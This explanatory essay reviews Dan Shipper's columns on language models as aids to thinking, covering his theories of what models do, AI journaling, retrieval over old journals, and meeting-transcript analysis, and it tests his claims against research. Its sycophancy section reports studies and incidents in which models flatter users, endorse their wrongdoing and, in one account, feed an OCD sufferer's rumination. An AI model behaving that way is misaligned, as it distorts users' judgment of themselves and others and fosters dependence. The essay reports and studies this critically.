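# Dan Shipper on Language Models as Aids to Thinking

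## Who Dan Shipper is and what he says language models do

Dan Shipper is a writer, programmer and entrepreneur who has published Chain of Thought, a column about working and thinking with AI, since November 2022. Most of the column concerns language models. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, summarize and converse. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, are well-known examples. Shipper often reports on experiments he has run on himself. He has loaded ten years of his journals into a model, used models to retrieve things he had read, and had them answer as a particular person would. He also returns often to the question of what these programs do and what that leaves for their users to do.

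Shipper told Daniel Cahn on the podcast Thinking Machines that he learned to program in middle school, after a biography of Bill Gates made him want to start a Microsoft rival called MegaSoft. He studied philosophy in college, started a software company called Firefly, and sold it to Pegasystems. In 2020 he and Nathan Baschez launched Every as a bundle of business newsletters. Shipper is chief executive of Every, which now has a staff of about 30, publishes articles about AI, and sells software that uses it.

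### What Every sells

Every's software business is relevant to how far readers should trust the column. One subscription covers the company's articles and its software, which includes an email assistant, a file organizer, a writing tool and a dictation app. *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, lists the price as $20 a month, while Every's own site lists it as $30. Every also sells AI training and consulting, and it reported annual recurring revenue of $2 million in February 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let its staff test new models before release.

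Some of the essays also had sponsors with a stake in their subject. Mindsera, which sells an AI journal, sponsored the March 2023 essay in which Shipper says a personal store of notes will become very valuable. Reflect, a notes app with a built-in AI assistant, sponsored *LLMs Turn Every Question Into an Answer* (June 2024), and the workspace company Notion sponsored *How Language Models Work* (May 2024). The arguments suited the sponsors, but there is no sign that any sponsor shaped them.

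Shipper answers this kind of worry by saying that Every sells independent verdicts. "No one trusts a model company to tell you where they objectively sit," he told Platformer's Casey Newton, and he expects that role to survive however good the models get. At least one of Every's reviews is good evidence of this independence. In July 2026 Every published a *Vibe Check*, its name for a review of a new model, on Anthropic's Sonnet 5. The staff writer Katie Parrott reported that every use for it had a cheaper, faster or smarter alternative, and that a colleague had watched it work for three hours on a broken piece of software without progress. None of the five staff members who gave a verdict planned to make it their default. Shipper says the laboratories ask for his opinion before he publishes, and that the conversations occasionally get heated.

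The review is decent evidence that Every will tell its readers to avoid a particular model. But Sonnet 5 lost to other models, some of them Anthropic's own. Whether a person thinks better with a language model than without one is a different question, and all of Every's interests favor answering yes.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Developers repeat this on text from a large part of the internet. To answer a question, the model treats it as the start of a text, picks a likely next token, adds it to the end, and repeats the process on the longer text until it reaches a stopping point. Shipper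 compares this loop to a snowball rolling downhill. After the initial training, developers usually train the model further by having it attempt tasks and having a person or a program score the attempts.

A trained model draws on the internal numbers set during training and on the text in front of it. The context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. The GPT-3 models that Shipper started with could take a few thousand tokens, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 could take a million.

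When a collection of documents is too big for the context window, developers use retrieval. Their software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It stores these in a vector database. When someone asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too, finds the closest chunks, and puts them into the context window along with the question. If it picks the wrong chunks, the model answers from those, often as fluently as it would from the right ones.

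### The reasoning engine

Shipper based his first general account of the models, *GPT-4 Is a Reasoning Engine*, on this difference between what a model has learned and what someone gives it. He published it in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4.

Shipper begins with Percival Lowell, a Boston astronomer who in 1894 saw dark straight lines on Mars through his telescope. Lowell reasoned that they were canals, dug by a struggling civilization to bring water from the polar ice caps, and spent years drawing them. NASA's Mariner probes photographed the planet in the 1960s and found no canals. According to Shipper, the lines were craters that blurred together in Lowell's weak telescope. Lowell reasoned well but had bad information, and Shipper draws the lesson that reasoning without knowledge can become "compelling, confident fabrication."

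GPT-4 could get the top mark on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. When Shipper asked it who he was, it correctly described him as a co-founder of companies, but it named Superhuman and Reify, neither of which he had founded. A version of ChatGPT that could search the web gave a good answer to the same question. Since the underlying model was the same, he credits the improvement to the information from the search.

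From this he concludes that access to knowledge limits the usefulness of AI at least as much as reasoning power does. He credits the idea to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom he had heard the week before describing GPT models as reasoning engines rather than databases of knowledge. He therefore predicts that databases will matter as much to progress as the models themselves, and suggests investing in the companies that make vector databases. He also predicts that people who have saved and organized their reading will have a head start, a prediction that grew into his forecast of a "copilot for the mind."

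One question and two answers reasonably show that retrieval can correct a model on an obscure fact. They don't support Shipper's broader claim that training mostly improves a model's reasoning rather than its knowledge. His own example counts against that claim, because top marks in biology require a lot of biological knowledge, and GPT-4 got all of its knowledge of the subject from training. A better reading is that models contain a lot of information about subjects that many people have written about and are unreliable on other subjects, including Shipper himself in 2023. The practical advice is the same for anyone who wants help with their own notes, because no model has learned those in training.

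### The summarizer

Ten months later, in *ChatGPT and the Future of the Human Mind* (January 2024), Shipper asked what the models' abilities imply about human ones. He began with the dread he felt, as a writer, when he first saw a computer write, and drew on the history of psychiatry to overcome it.

In the late 1940s the doctor J. F. Cade noticed that the urine of manic patients was toxic to guinea pigs. He suspected uric acid, so he dissolved some in a lithium solution and injected it into the animals, which became strangely calm. Cade then gave lithium to his manic patients, and their mania lifted. Doctors had lumped manic depression together with ordinary depression, but lithium treated one and not the other, which showed that they were separate illnesses. Shipper calls this a lever that becomes a lens, and the psychiatrist Peter Kramer, in *Listening to Prozac*, calls it "pharmacological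 dissection."

He wants to use ChatGPT to do the same to the word "intellect," by finding out what the program does well and separating that ability from the others people have grouped under the name. Shipper says that ChatGPT is good at summarizing, by which he means reformatting and recombining existing knowledge to suit a new purpose. When a reader objected that ChatGPT did more than summarize, he replied that he was using the word "in the broadest sense." He supports his view by citing the cognitive scientist Alison Gopnik, who with colleagues describes language models as "powerful and efficient imitation engines." Gopnik groups them with writing, the printing press and the internet, as technologies that pass what some people know on to others.

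When Shipper looked at his own work, he found summaries in most of his emails, most of his code, and much of that essay. He used ChatGPT to summarize Kramer's story about lithium. He says he lost little by handing over the task, because summary had been "creative drudgery," and the rest of the work was easier to see without it. The hard parts of the essay were living the life behind it, reading widely, and coming to terms with ChatGPT.

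The analogy has a weakness. Lithium could separate two illnesses because its effects were specific and did not change. ChatGPT in January 2024 was one version of a technology that its makers were improving every few months, so using it to draw a similar distinction would give a different result each year. Shipper partly admits this when he writes that models "aren't very good at discovering new things thus far."

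### Compressors and expanders

In April 2024 Shipper began a series, planned in five parts, to develop the description. *What Can Language Models Actually Do?* sets out three things that models do to text. They compress a long prompt into a short response, expand a short prompt into a long response, and translate a prompt from one form into another. He infers a fourth process behind all three, remixing, in which the model blends two or more texts and finds points between them. He calls this a sketch based on experience, closer to psychology than to physics. Compression is a narrower version of his earlier idea of models as summarizers. When Every reissued the essay in February 2025, the editor in chief, Kate Lee, described it as being about models as "compressors—or summarizers—of text."

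Engineers use the word compression in a stricter sense than Shipper does. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Deletang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) starts from the established result that any predictive model can serve as a lossless compressor, which allows the original text to be recovered exactly. If a model gives the next token probability *p*, an efficient code needs about −log₂ *p* bits to record it. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten, so better prediction makes smaller files. Shipper's compression loses text permanently. Nobody can rebuild a book from ChatGPT's paragraph about it, and someone who reads only the paragraph depends on the model's selection of what to leave out.

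Shipper sounds more excited in the June essay, on expansion, than in the other one. He says computers used to store and move text but rarely produced any, while now a few typed sentences can be expanded into pages. Books and Google could answer only questions that somebody had already answered, he says, but a model can try to answer a new one, such as whether Dan Shipper has ever expressed skepticism about AI. He distinguishes comprehensive, contextual and creative expansions. The comprehensive kind resembles a private encyclopedia, and his examples include the history of Roman kings and what to do about a tick on one's arm. He argues that it is better than earlier sources because it is fast and takes follow-up questions.

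Shipper says this works because a model always predicts what comes next, so a question already points to the beginning of its answer. He is right, but the same process produces an answer even when the model has no information to base it on, which is how GPT-4 came to name Superhuman and Reify. This problem matters more to someone with a tick on their arm than the essay suggests.

### Intuition instead of rules

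By October 2025 Shipper was publishing extracts from a book in progress, and his claims had become broader. *Seeing Like a Language Model*, the first of six parts, is about intelligence in general. He argues that Western thought since Socrates has treated knowledge as what a person can state explicitly, and that language models show that this leaves out intuition.

Shipper's main example is a machine for scheduling appointments. A programmer starts with a few sensible rules about free slots, but an urgent request means the machine also needs a rule for urgency. Urgency depends on which clients matter, which depends on who is likely to sign a contract, how much they might pay, and which client came through a friend the executive wants to impress. Each rule requires more rules, and he says the early AI researchers who tried to build intelligence from symbols and explicit rules got stuck in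 the same way. Neural networks, the kind of program that includes language models, got further because they pick up patterns from examples without anyone stating a rule. In Big Think's *How large language models view our world*, Shipper adds that intuition sets the frame within which rational thought works, and that people need both.

This is a fair outline of the history, and it explains why a model can help with a messy personal question that no programmer foresaw. The philosophy is weaker. Shipper says that the notion of causation "breaks down" in a web of influences, and gives the example of depression and poor performance at work, where each can cause the other. But two causes running in opposite directions are still causes, and a person deciding whether to treat the depression or change jobs needs to know how strong each one is. His account also conflicts somewhat with the one he gave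 in 2023, when he described the program as a good reasoner short of facts. He now uses it to represent intuition as opposed to explicit reasoning.

### The residue of human expertise

In August 2026, Shipper told Platformer that AI is "trained on the residue of human expertise," meaning problems that people have already solved. In his account, each new user has a slightly different problem, so the model's answer is close but doesn't quite fit, and an expert has to finish the job.

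He had made the full argument in May, in *After Automation*. He argued that models reproduce the competence shown in old code, prose and support tickets and make it cheap. Because everyone uses the same models, the output looks alike. Readers and customers tire of it and want something that fits their own situation. That takes an expert, so automation creates more expert work. At Every, the AI customer-service agent closed 81 of 202 conversations in one week without a human, and the employee who runs customer service now spends more time on hard cases and on improving the system.

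Shipper uses an in-house test to answer the objection that models will soon do the expert's part as well. In the test, a model has to rewrite a badly built piece of software from first principles. GPT-5.5 scored 62 out of 100, about 30 points above Anthropic's Opus 4.7, while human senior engineers score in the high 80s or low 90s. Shipper expects models to reach that range within a year. But the score depends on the prompt, which already hints that a rewrite is the right idea. He says the score falls close to zero when the model is asked to fix the errors one at a time. Someone has to decide how to frame the problem, and he thinks people will still do this even after artificial general intelligence arrives, because companies build these systems to pursue goals that people give them.

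### Proofs and ciphers

Read literally, the January 2024 remark about discovery applied only to its time, and it no longer holds. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on his website that he had, "working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis," a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.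 At the end of November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, found by its unreleased Claude models, on encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two standards, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, but it is still a new result.

This is a bigger problem for the "residue" argument than for the old remark, because the argument gives a reason why models should be limited to solved problems, and nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis. The argument also leaves out the second stage of training, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts. When a program such as Lean can check the answer, a model can learn from more than what people left behind.

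Shipper could still describe the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as remixing, and perhaps it is. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account of the work. He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. But most human mathematics recombines older ideas too, and if remixing can produce a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years, calling a model a remixer no longer tells anyone what it can't do.

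His claim about frames fits this case better. Riemann posed the problem, and Alpöge chose to work on it and guided the work. Experts also had plenty left to do afterwards. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop."

### What could count against him

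That last detail closely resembles a case Shipper had imagined in the January 2024 essay. He says that if ChatGPT had been good at finding new knowledge and terrible at summarizing, he would have praised the human ability to summarize instead. "I define what's interesting by what I can uniquely do," he writes, and he considers this healthy adaptability.

Shipper's view holds up as a claim about how people cope, and researchers could test it by following translators or illustrators whose skills had lost market value to see whether their sense of worth recovers as quickly as his did. His only evidence is his own experience as a founder whose business grows with the technology. He grants that some jobs built on summarizing may disappear.

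Taken as a claim that humans will always have some distinctive ability, it can't be proved wrong, because he has said in advance that he would accept any result. He made this a general principle in 2026, on his podcast the day after *After Automation* came out. In *Transcript: 'We Automated Everything With AI and Tripled Our Headcount'*, he argued that any human advantage someone can state becomes a target on which a model can improve. The essay says of the human remainder: "You can't say what 'it' is, but it exists because you exist." That may be true, but a difference nobody can describe doesn't help a person decide which parts of their thinking to hand to a machine.

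*After Automation* makes some claims that could turn out false. Shipper says his view would change if models began to pursue their own goals, regardless of what their human operators wanted. He also predicts growing demand for experts. Every's hiring is poor evidence for that, since its revenue tripled in 2025 and growing companies hire anyway. If senior engineers' pay and job numbers fell while the world produced far more software, that would be good evidence against it.

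## Using a language model to keep and question a journal

Shipper had kept a journal for ten years before he tried writing one with a language model. He thinks journaling works because it gets worries out of his head and shows him patterns in his thinking. His essay for Every, *GPT-3 Is the Best Journal I've Ever Used* (2023), lists the problems with doing it on paper. A blank page is hard to start on, and summing up the day can feel silly. A prompt like "What are you grateful for today?" might work for a few weeks and then stop helping. And since he seldom reread old entries, he got less out of them than he should have.

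In January 2023 Shipper published two experiments, a week apart. In the first he wrote his journal as a conversation with GPT-3, and in the second he had GPT-3 search his old entries.

### Writing in conversation

Shipper got the idea from the tweets of Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI. He started in the OpenAI Playground, a web page with a text box for trying out prompts. Mina Fahmi, a product manager at Facebook, suggested giving the model a persona. Shipper described a typical prompt in an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 082*. The user tells the model to play Socrates, be warm and friendly, give no advice, and ask good questions about whatever the user is facing. The user then answers, and the model replies in character. GPT-3 keeps nothing between requests, so the software has to send it the persona and the whole conversation so far each time.

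He also tried the Buddha and Jesus but liked Socrates best, because that persona was good at getting to the root of a problem and finding small steps to take. When he got bored of Socrates, he had GPT-3 act as a psychoanalyst, a cognitive behavioral therapist, and an expert in Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the self as a collection of parts. He also had it interpret dreams in the manner of Jung. He says he doesn't know whether dream interpretation works, but that it helped him put feelings into words.

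Two of his prompts are easy to copy. For gratitude, the model asks for three things he is grateful for, then asks about the details to get past his stock answers. For values, he pasted in a sample dialogue from *Values in Therapy*, a book on acceptance and commitment therapy, and told GPT-3 to generalize from it. In both cases he does the writing and the model mostly asks questions. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a paper on AI help with gratitude writing, gives a good reason for this division of work, which is that the reflection in a well-being exercise may matter at least as much as the finished text.

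GPT-3 kept no memory between sessions and sometimes repeated its questions, so Shipper built a small web app that stored what he had written and saved a summary of each session. In October 2023 he republished the essay as *ChatGPT Is the Best Journal I've Ever Used*. He reported that GPT-4 was less repetitive, more factual and better at reasoning, and could take in twice as much text. He was still using ChatGPT as a coach, and said it was helping him to think more strategically and be less agreeable. Every republished the essay in September 2024 as *AI Journaling Changed My Life*. This version still opens with what he had been doing "for the past few weeks," so a reader could easily mistake his early 2023 report on GPT-3 for a new one.

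Shipper expected a conversation to stay fresh for longer than a paper prompt because the replies depend on what he writes. One small study provides some evidence against this. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) had 26 university students do daily exercises at home for two weeks, with either a chatbot or a small robot that ran on a language model. Engagement and intimacy rose over time with the robot but fell with the chatbot, even though Shipper thinks a paper prompt takes longer than two weeks to go stale. However, the students were doing set exercises rather than writing about whatever they liked.

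### A therapy session and ten years of entries

The second experiment started with a therapy session. Shipper had noticed that ChatGPT was good at summarizing a draft he was stuck on, and he wondered what else it could summarize. In *Can GPT-3 Explain My Past and Tell My Future?* (2023), he says he asked his therapist whether he could record a session and give the transcript to the model. They agreed on how he would use the recording and what he would share. Afterwards he pasted part of the transcript into ChatGPT and asked for a summary.

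He says the summary correctly identified what he was dealing with and named a feeling he had never named himself. He felt relieved, and he could recognize the named feeling when it came back. He warns readers in therapy not to do this without explicitly discussing it with their therapist.

Next he wanted to try far more material. He told Rutt that ten years of entries might come to between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens, while GPT-3 could take about 4,000, or roughly eight pages. So he used retrieval, with a free software library called GPT Index. The setup took him a few hours and works like this:

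1. He puts his digital entries in a folder, and a short script splits them into chunks.
2. The software indexes the chunks so that it can search them.
3. He asks a question, and the software retrieves the chunks most relevant to it.
4. GPT-3 summarizes those chunks, then summarizes the summaries, and repeats this until it has one answer.
5. The program displays the answer.

Shipper's first question was "When in his life has the author been the happiest?" He wrote "the author" because GPT-3 didn't know his name. He told the model to name specific moments and what caused the happiness, and to be truthful and not make anything up. If it couldn't find a specific moment, it shouldn't summarize, and it should look for moments that were surprising.

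GPT-3 picked out a walk on a beach on Koh Phangan, in Thailand. Shipper had set out feeling somber, started thinking of ideas for a startup novel in the style of Alain de Botton, and ended up feeling much lighter. The answer, which Shipper greeted with "Jackpot," also listed things that had made him happy at other times, including reading, building things, watching football, and the time just after a talk that had gone well.

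The beach is a good find, but it is weak evidence about when he was happiest. The software retrieves chunks close in meaning to the question, so it favors entries about happiness and can't find a good month in which he wrote nothing. He also asked for surprising moments, which may not be the happiest ones. The list at the end is mostly general, although he had asked for specific moments.

Telling the model not to make anything up is worthwhile but unreliable, since a model can answer just as fluently from the wrong chunks of the journal. It is safer to ask for the date and exact words of the entry behind each claim, and then open the entry to check. Shipper told Rutt that some of the answers were garbage, but many others were things he might not have remembered or found by himself. That is a good record for a search tool if the user can recognize the bad answers, but it is less reassuring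 when the user can't answer the question either.

### From journals to meetings

By 2025 Shipper was applying the same idea to records of what he did at work. In April, in Every's review of OpenAI's o3, he wrote that the model had "flagged every single time I sidestepped conflict in my meeting transcripts." In July, in the Lenny's Podcast episode *The AI-native startup*, he described doing something similar with Claude Code, an Anthropic program that can work through files on a user's computer. He puts his meeting notes in a folder and asks Claude Code to read them all and list every time he subtly avoided conflict. It writes a to-do list, goes through the files one by one, takes notes, and gives him a summary. In *Everyone should be using Claude Code more* (Rachitsky, 2025), he says he does this with recordings of his meetings.

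This is better than the 2023 method in two ways. Claude Code reads all the files, so it doesn't depend on a search to pick the right passages. And a meeting transcript includes what the other people said, while a journal gives only Shipper's side.

The weak part is Shipper's question, because asking for all the times he avoided conflict assumes that there were some, and a model can usually find something that fits. Someone who agrees in a meeting may be avoiding a fight, or may just agree. Shipper couldn't know that o3 had caught "every single time" unless he had gone through the transcripts himself. He could test the answer by starting a new session, asking for the times he had faced conflict directly, and seeing whether any of the same passages came up. He could also ask a colleague to mark up the transcript of one of the meetings.

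Gang Rui, another user in Rachitsky's collection, uses a version that is easier to check. Each week a command compares Rui's journal entries with a log of changes to Rui's code and points out gaps between what Rui said and did.

Noticing a habit may not change it. *Not All Nudges Land* (2026), a study of journaling with prompts from an AI, concludes that some behaviors respond to the prompts better than others and that some intentions never lead to a change. Shipper's colleagues would know better than he does whether he has become less agreeable.

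### Expressive writing and quick comfort

Research on journaling gives another way to judge the practice. James Pennebaker, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, is best known for his work on expressive writing. In the standard procedure, which goes back to a study he did with Beall, people write about traumatic or stressful past experiences (*Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain*, 2026). Studies have found that this writing can cause distress in the short term but bring psychological and health benefits in the long term, according to *The Words That Can't Be Shared* (2026).

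If so, how people feel right after writing is a poor measure of how much it helped them, but it is what the most direct comparison measures. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had 334 people talk with a chatbot and 193 people write journal entries on the same topics, which ranged from gratitude to depression. Afterwards everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100. The chatbot group was happier on nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was largest for the unpleasant ones. The chatbot took a more positive tone than the person in 90% of cases, and people talking about something negative gradually became more positive.

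The effect looks real, since what people wrote before the chatbot's first reply was much the same in both groups. But the journal entries were too short to expect much from. People had about a minute per topic and wrote 12 words on average, while each chatbot conversation lasted about five minutes.

Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, gave journaling a fairer test. For at least five minutes each evening, 52 people at a Singapore university talked to ChatGPT as a friend for five days and journaled for another five, in random order. They reported higher self-esteem after journaling than after talking to ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because self-esteem was one of about ten exploratory measures and the researchers took no baseline, but it suggests that the chatbot's advantage may not last a week.

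*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports similar evidence from a month-long experiment that compared relationship-seeking models with relationship-avoiding ones. The relationship-seeking models improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more, but this benefit shrank with repeated sessions, and they did not improve people's psychological or social health.

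In *GPT as a friend* (2023), Pennebaker argued that a future GPT could learn about a person's life, give useful feedback, and notice mood changes the person had missed. He thought lonely people might benefit most. But he also wrote that the versions available then were "not close to acceptable" and that developers would have to test the technology exhaustively.

Shipper wrote that a new friend doesn't usually undermine old friendships, and asked why a GPT friend would. There is now some evidence against this argument. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the characters predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. In a four-week trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues found that people who used a chatbot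 more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). Neither result proves that chatbots cause loneliness, since lonely people may use them more.

Randomized trials and meta-analyses support using chatbots designed for mental health to help with symptoms of anxiety and depression, according to Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*. Shipper, though, used a general-purpose model with a prompt he had written himself.

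### Sycophancy

Shipper sees GPT-3's warmth as an advantage. He describes the model as a guide that "shows unconditional positive regard and acceptance" for whatever he is feeling. The danger is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common this is. They gave 11 models questions from people seeking advice, and the models endorsed what the person had done about 50% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. For 51% of these posts, on average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong.

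The researchers then tested how this affects people by having 800 participants discuss a real conflict of their own, over eight rounds, with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. People who talked to it rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. In another experiment, with 804 people and imagined conflicts, the effects on judgment and willingness to repair were larger.

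This is strong evidence, and it applies directly to a journal. Someone writing about a fight with a friend gives the model one side of the story. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so a user could ask the model to consider the friend's side. The experiments measured what people intended to do rather than what they did, but people seem to act on this kind of advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

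Users' preference for agreement can also make the models worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company's explanation, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, was that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

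Shipper's Socrates prompt probably helps, because it asks for questions and forbids advice. Without such a prompt, models tend to comment on what the user wrote rather than ask about it. In June 2026 Notsu and colleagues sent 54 invented messages about everyday emotional difficulties to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no other instructions. Of the 162 replies, 90% validated the user's experience and 67% interpreted it, but only 35% invited the user to explore it. Claude invited exploration in about two-thirds of its replies and Gemini in fewer than one in ten, so a person who wants to be asked questions should say so or choose the model carefully. These figures don't measure sycophancy, because validating a feeling is different from endorsing what someone did about it.

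### Feeling understood and being described accurately

When Shipper read the summary of his therapy session, he felt that "the AI knew me better than I knew myself." That feeling is valuable, but it doesn't show that the summary was accurate, and most of the favorable research measures the feeling rather than accuracy.

In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025), 830 people read replies to written scenarios about couples in therapy. They could rarely tell ChatGPT's replies from those of 13 therapists, and they generally rated ChatGPT's higher on key principles of therapy. This shows that the replies read well, but the couples were fictional, so the study can't show that the replies would have helped them. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (2025), Luo, Wang and colleagues surveyed 270 people in 29 countries who regularly used ChatGPT for emotional support. According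 to Notsu and colleagues, regular users like these find it helpful because it validates them and lets them express themselves freely. But most people who had found it useless would have stopped using it, and so wouldn't have been in the survey.

Shipper could judge whether the summary had the week's events right, because he knew what he had been dealing with. The summary's new name for his feeling is harder to judge. Notsu and colleagues found that 32% of the replies in their study attributed an emotion to the user that the user hadn't mentioned. They note that the right label can make an emotion less intense, but that models' labels may be wrong when the emotion is negative. Therapists usually help clients find the word for themselves, which gives clients a chance to reject it.

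Shipper kept recognizing the feeling later, which is some evidence that his label was right. But a person who has just learned a word for a feeling may start to see it everywhere. His therapist had been in the room and could have told him whether the word fit. Shipper could also ask the model to summarize several sessions without identifying details, then try to match each summary to its session. If he couldn't, the summaries would be too general to tell him much.

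Shipper noticed another problem with feeling understood by a robot, which is that its sympathy seems to mean little. He cites Koko, an app on which people support one another. Its founder, Rob Morris, reported that users rated replies written with GPT-3's help above replies people wrote alone, but that Koko stopped using it because the replies didn't feel genuine. Shipper expects this objection to fade for most people, and points out that nobody minds being moved by the pixels of a film. He may be right, but getting used to a chatbot's sympathy doesn't make what it says more accurate.

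It can even make the errors harder to see. In Prospect's *Why I should never have used ChatGPT as an OCD therapist* (2025), a writer with obsessive-compulsive disorder describes turning to ChatGPT after a panic attack and finding it warm and calming. Over several weeks, the writer came to trust it like a trained professional. ChatGPT then repeatedly recommended a drastic life choice the writer didn't want to make, and the conversations fed the rumination the writer needed to stop. This is one person's account, but the writer knew a lot about therapy and had started out skeptical.

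When a reader of the January 2023 essay asked whether Shipper was promoting a therapy startup, he replied in the comments that he didn't think journaling with a model was "even close to a replacement for therapy." He told Rutt that it didn't replace his ordinary journal, his friends or his partner either.

### Who else gets to read it

To ask a language model questions about his journal, Shipper had to upload it to OpenAI. He told Rutt that he was comfortable with this but wasn't sure it was a good idea for the average person, and that he would prefer to run a model on his own computer or phone.

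Pennebaker was less worried. He wrote that banks, doctors and search engines already hold people's secrets, and he invited readers to compare how well they and readers' closest friends had kept them. His point about friends is fair, but ten years of journals may contain what someone really thinks of everyone they know, which is more personal than a bank's record of their purchases. A leak of the journals could do damage that can't be repaired the way a leaked card number can, by issuing a new card.

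Claude Code doesn't solve this problem. Rachitsky describes it as an AI "running locally," and the program does run on the user's computer, but the model normally runs on a company's servers, so the text of the files it reads is sent there. A model that runs entirely on the user's machine would keep the journal private, and several companies, including Meta and Mistral, publish models that people can download. Such a model can still flatter its user, since Cheng and colleagues included downloadable models in their tests.

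These records also affect other people. Shipper's therapist agreed to the recording and to rules about its use. Colleagues in a meeting deserve the same chance to agree, especially when the recording will be analyzed by an AI for signs of conflict. People mentioned in a journal usually can't be asked, but the writer can at least change their names before uploading it.

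## Using a language model to remember and apply what one reads

Shipper loves reading but remembers little of what he reads. In *GPT-4: A Copilot for the Mind* (March 2023), he says he has tried to fix this by highlighting passages, taking book notes, building a Zettelkasten (a collection of short, linked notes), and using Anki, a flashcard program that repeats each card at growing intervals. These helped a little, but the Zettelkasten was a lot of work and he rarely looked anything up in it, and Anki mostly made him good at answering Anki cards.

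He thinks they all fall short because he can't know when he will need a particular fact, quotation or idea. He can try to memorize everything, or file it and hope to come across the right note later. He wants the writers he has read to be around him all day while he works, instead of only at night before bed.

### An assistant that finds the passage

Shipper's solution is a copilot for the mind, an assistant that brings back what a person has read and thought when they need it. Whenever the user types, the software would search everything they have read and use what it finds to help finish the sentence. The user wouldn't have to tag anything, or even remember that a passage existed.

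Much of this argument had appeared two months earlier in Shipper's *The End of Organizing*. People sort their notes with tags, folders and links so they can find them again, which works when they know what a note is for. But a quotation from a book might end up in an essay, a decision, or a letter to a struggling friend, so it belongs in several places at once. People keep rearranging their systems and then give up on them. When they do find an old note, it often made sense only on the day they wrote it, and Shipper compares rereading such notes to looking at "stale garbage."

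He expected language models to tag and link notes, though he pointed out that simpler programs could already do it. The researcher Linus Lee had built a demo that linked notes by tracking how often words appeared. Models would also add to notes as the user wrote them and combine old ones into reports, so that someone starting an article would get the relevant ideas from books they had read. The most ambitious part was resurfacing old notes, which he modeled on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. It might offer a quotation to illustrate a point, past evidence for or against a decision, or notes from an earlier meeting to use in an email. He wrote that all that remained was to build it.

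The notes app Reflect sponsored the March essay, according to Every's original page, so this forecast suited its sponsor too.

### Collecting and organizing

*The End of Organizing* opens by claiming that the time people have spent organizing their notes "was probably wasted." Read literally, that contradicts Shipper's prediction two months later, in *GPT-4 Is a Reasoning Engine*, that people who "organize, store, and catalog" their reading will have a head start.

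The two claims are consistent if the valuable part is choosing what to keep. Glasp's *Dan Shipper*, a page of passages readers have highlighted in his work, includes his reasons for building a personal library. The copilot would draw on sources the user trusts, on subjects the user already thinks about, and its suggestions would be easy to take in because they would be familiar. By February 2024 Shipper had dropped the cataloging, and wrote that more personal data is better "even if it's disorganized."

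Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, divides the work similarly in *LLM Wiki* (2026). The person picks the sources, asks good questions and thinks about what the material means, while the model does the upkeep, such as fixing cross-references in 15 files at once. Karpathy says people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value. His argument is a more careful version of Shipper's, and current models can do the upkeep he describes.

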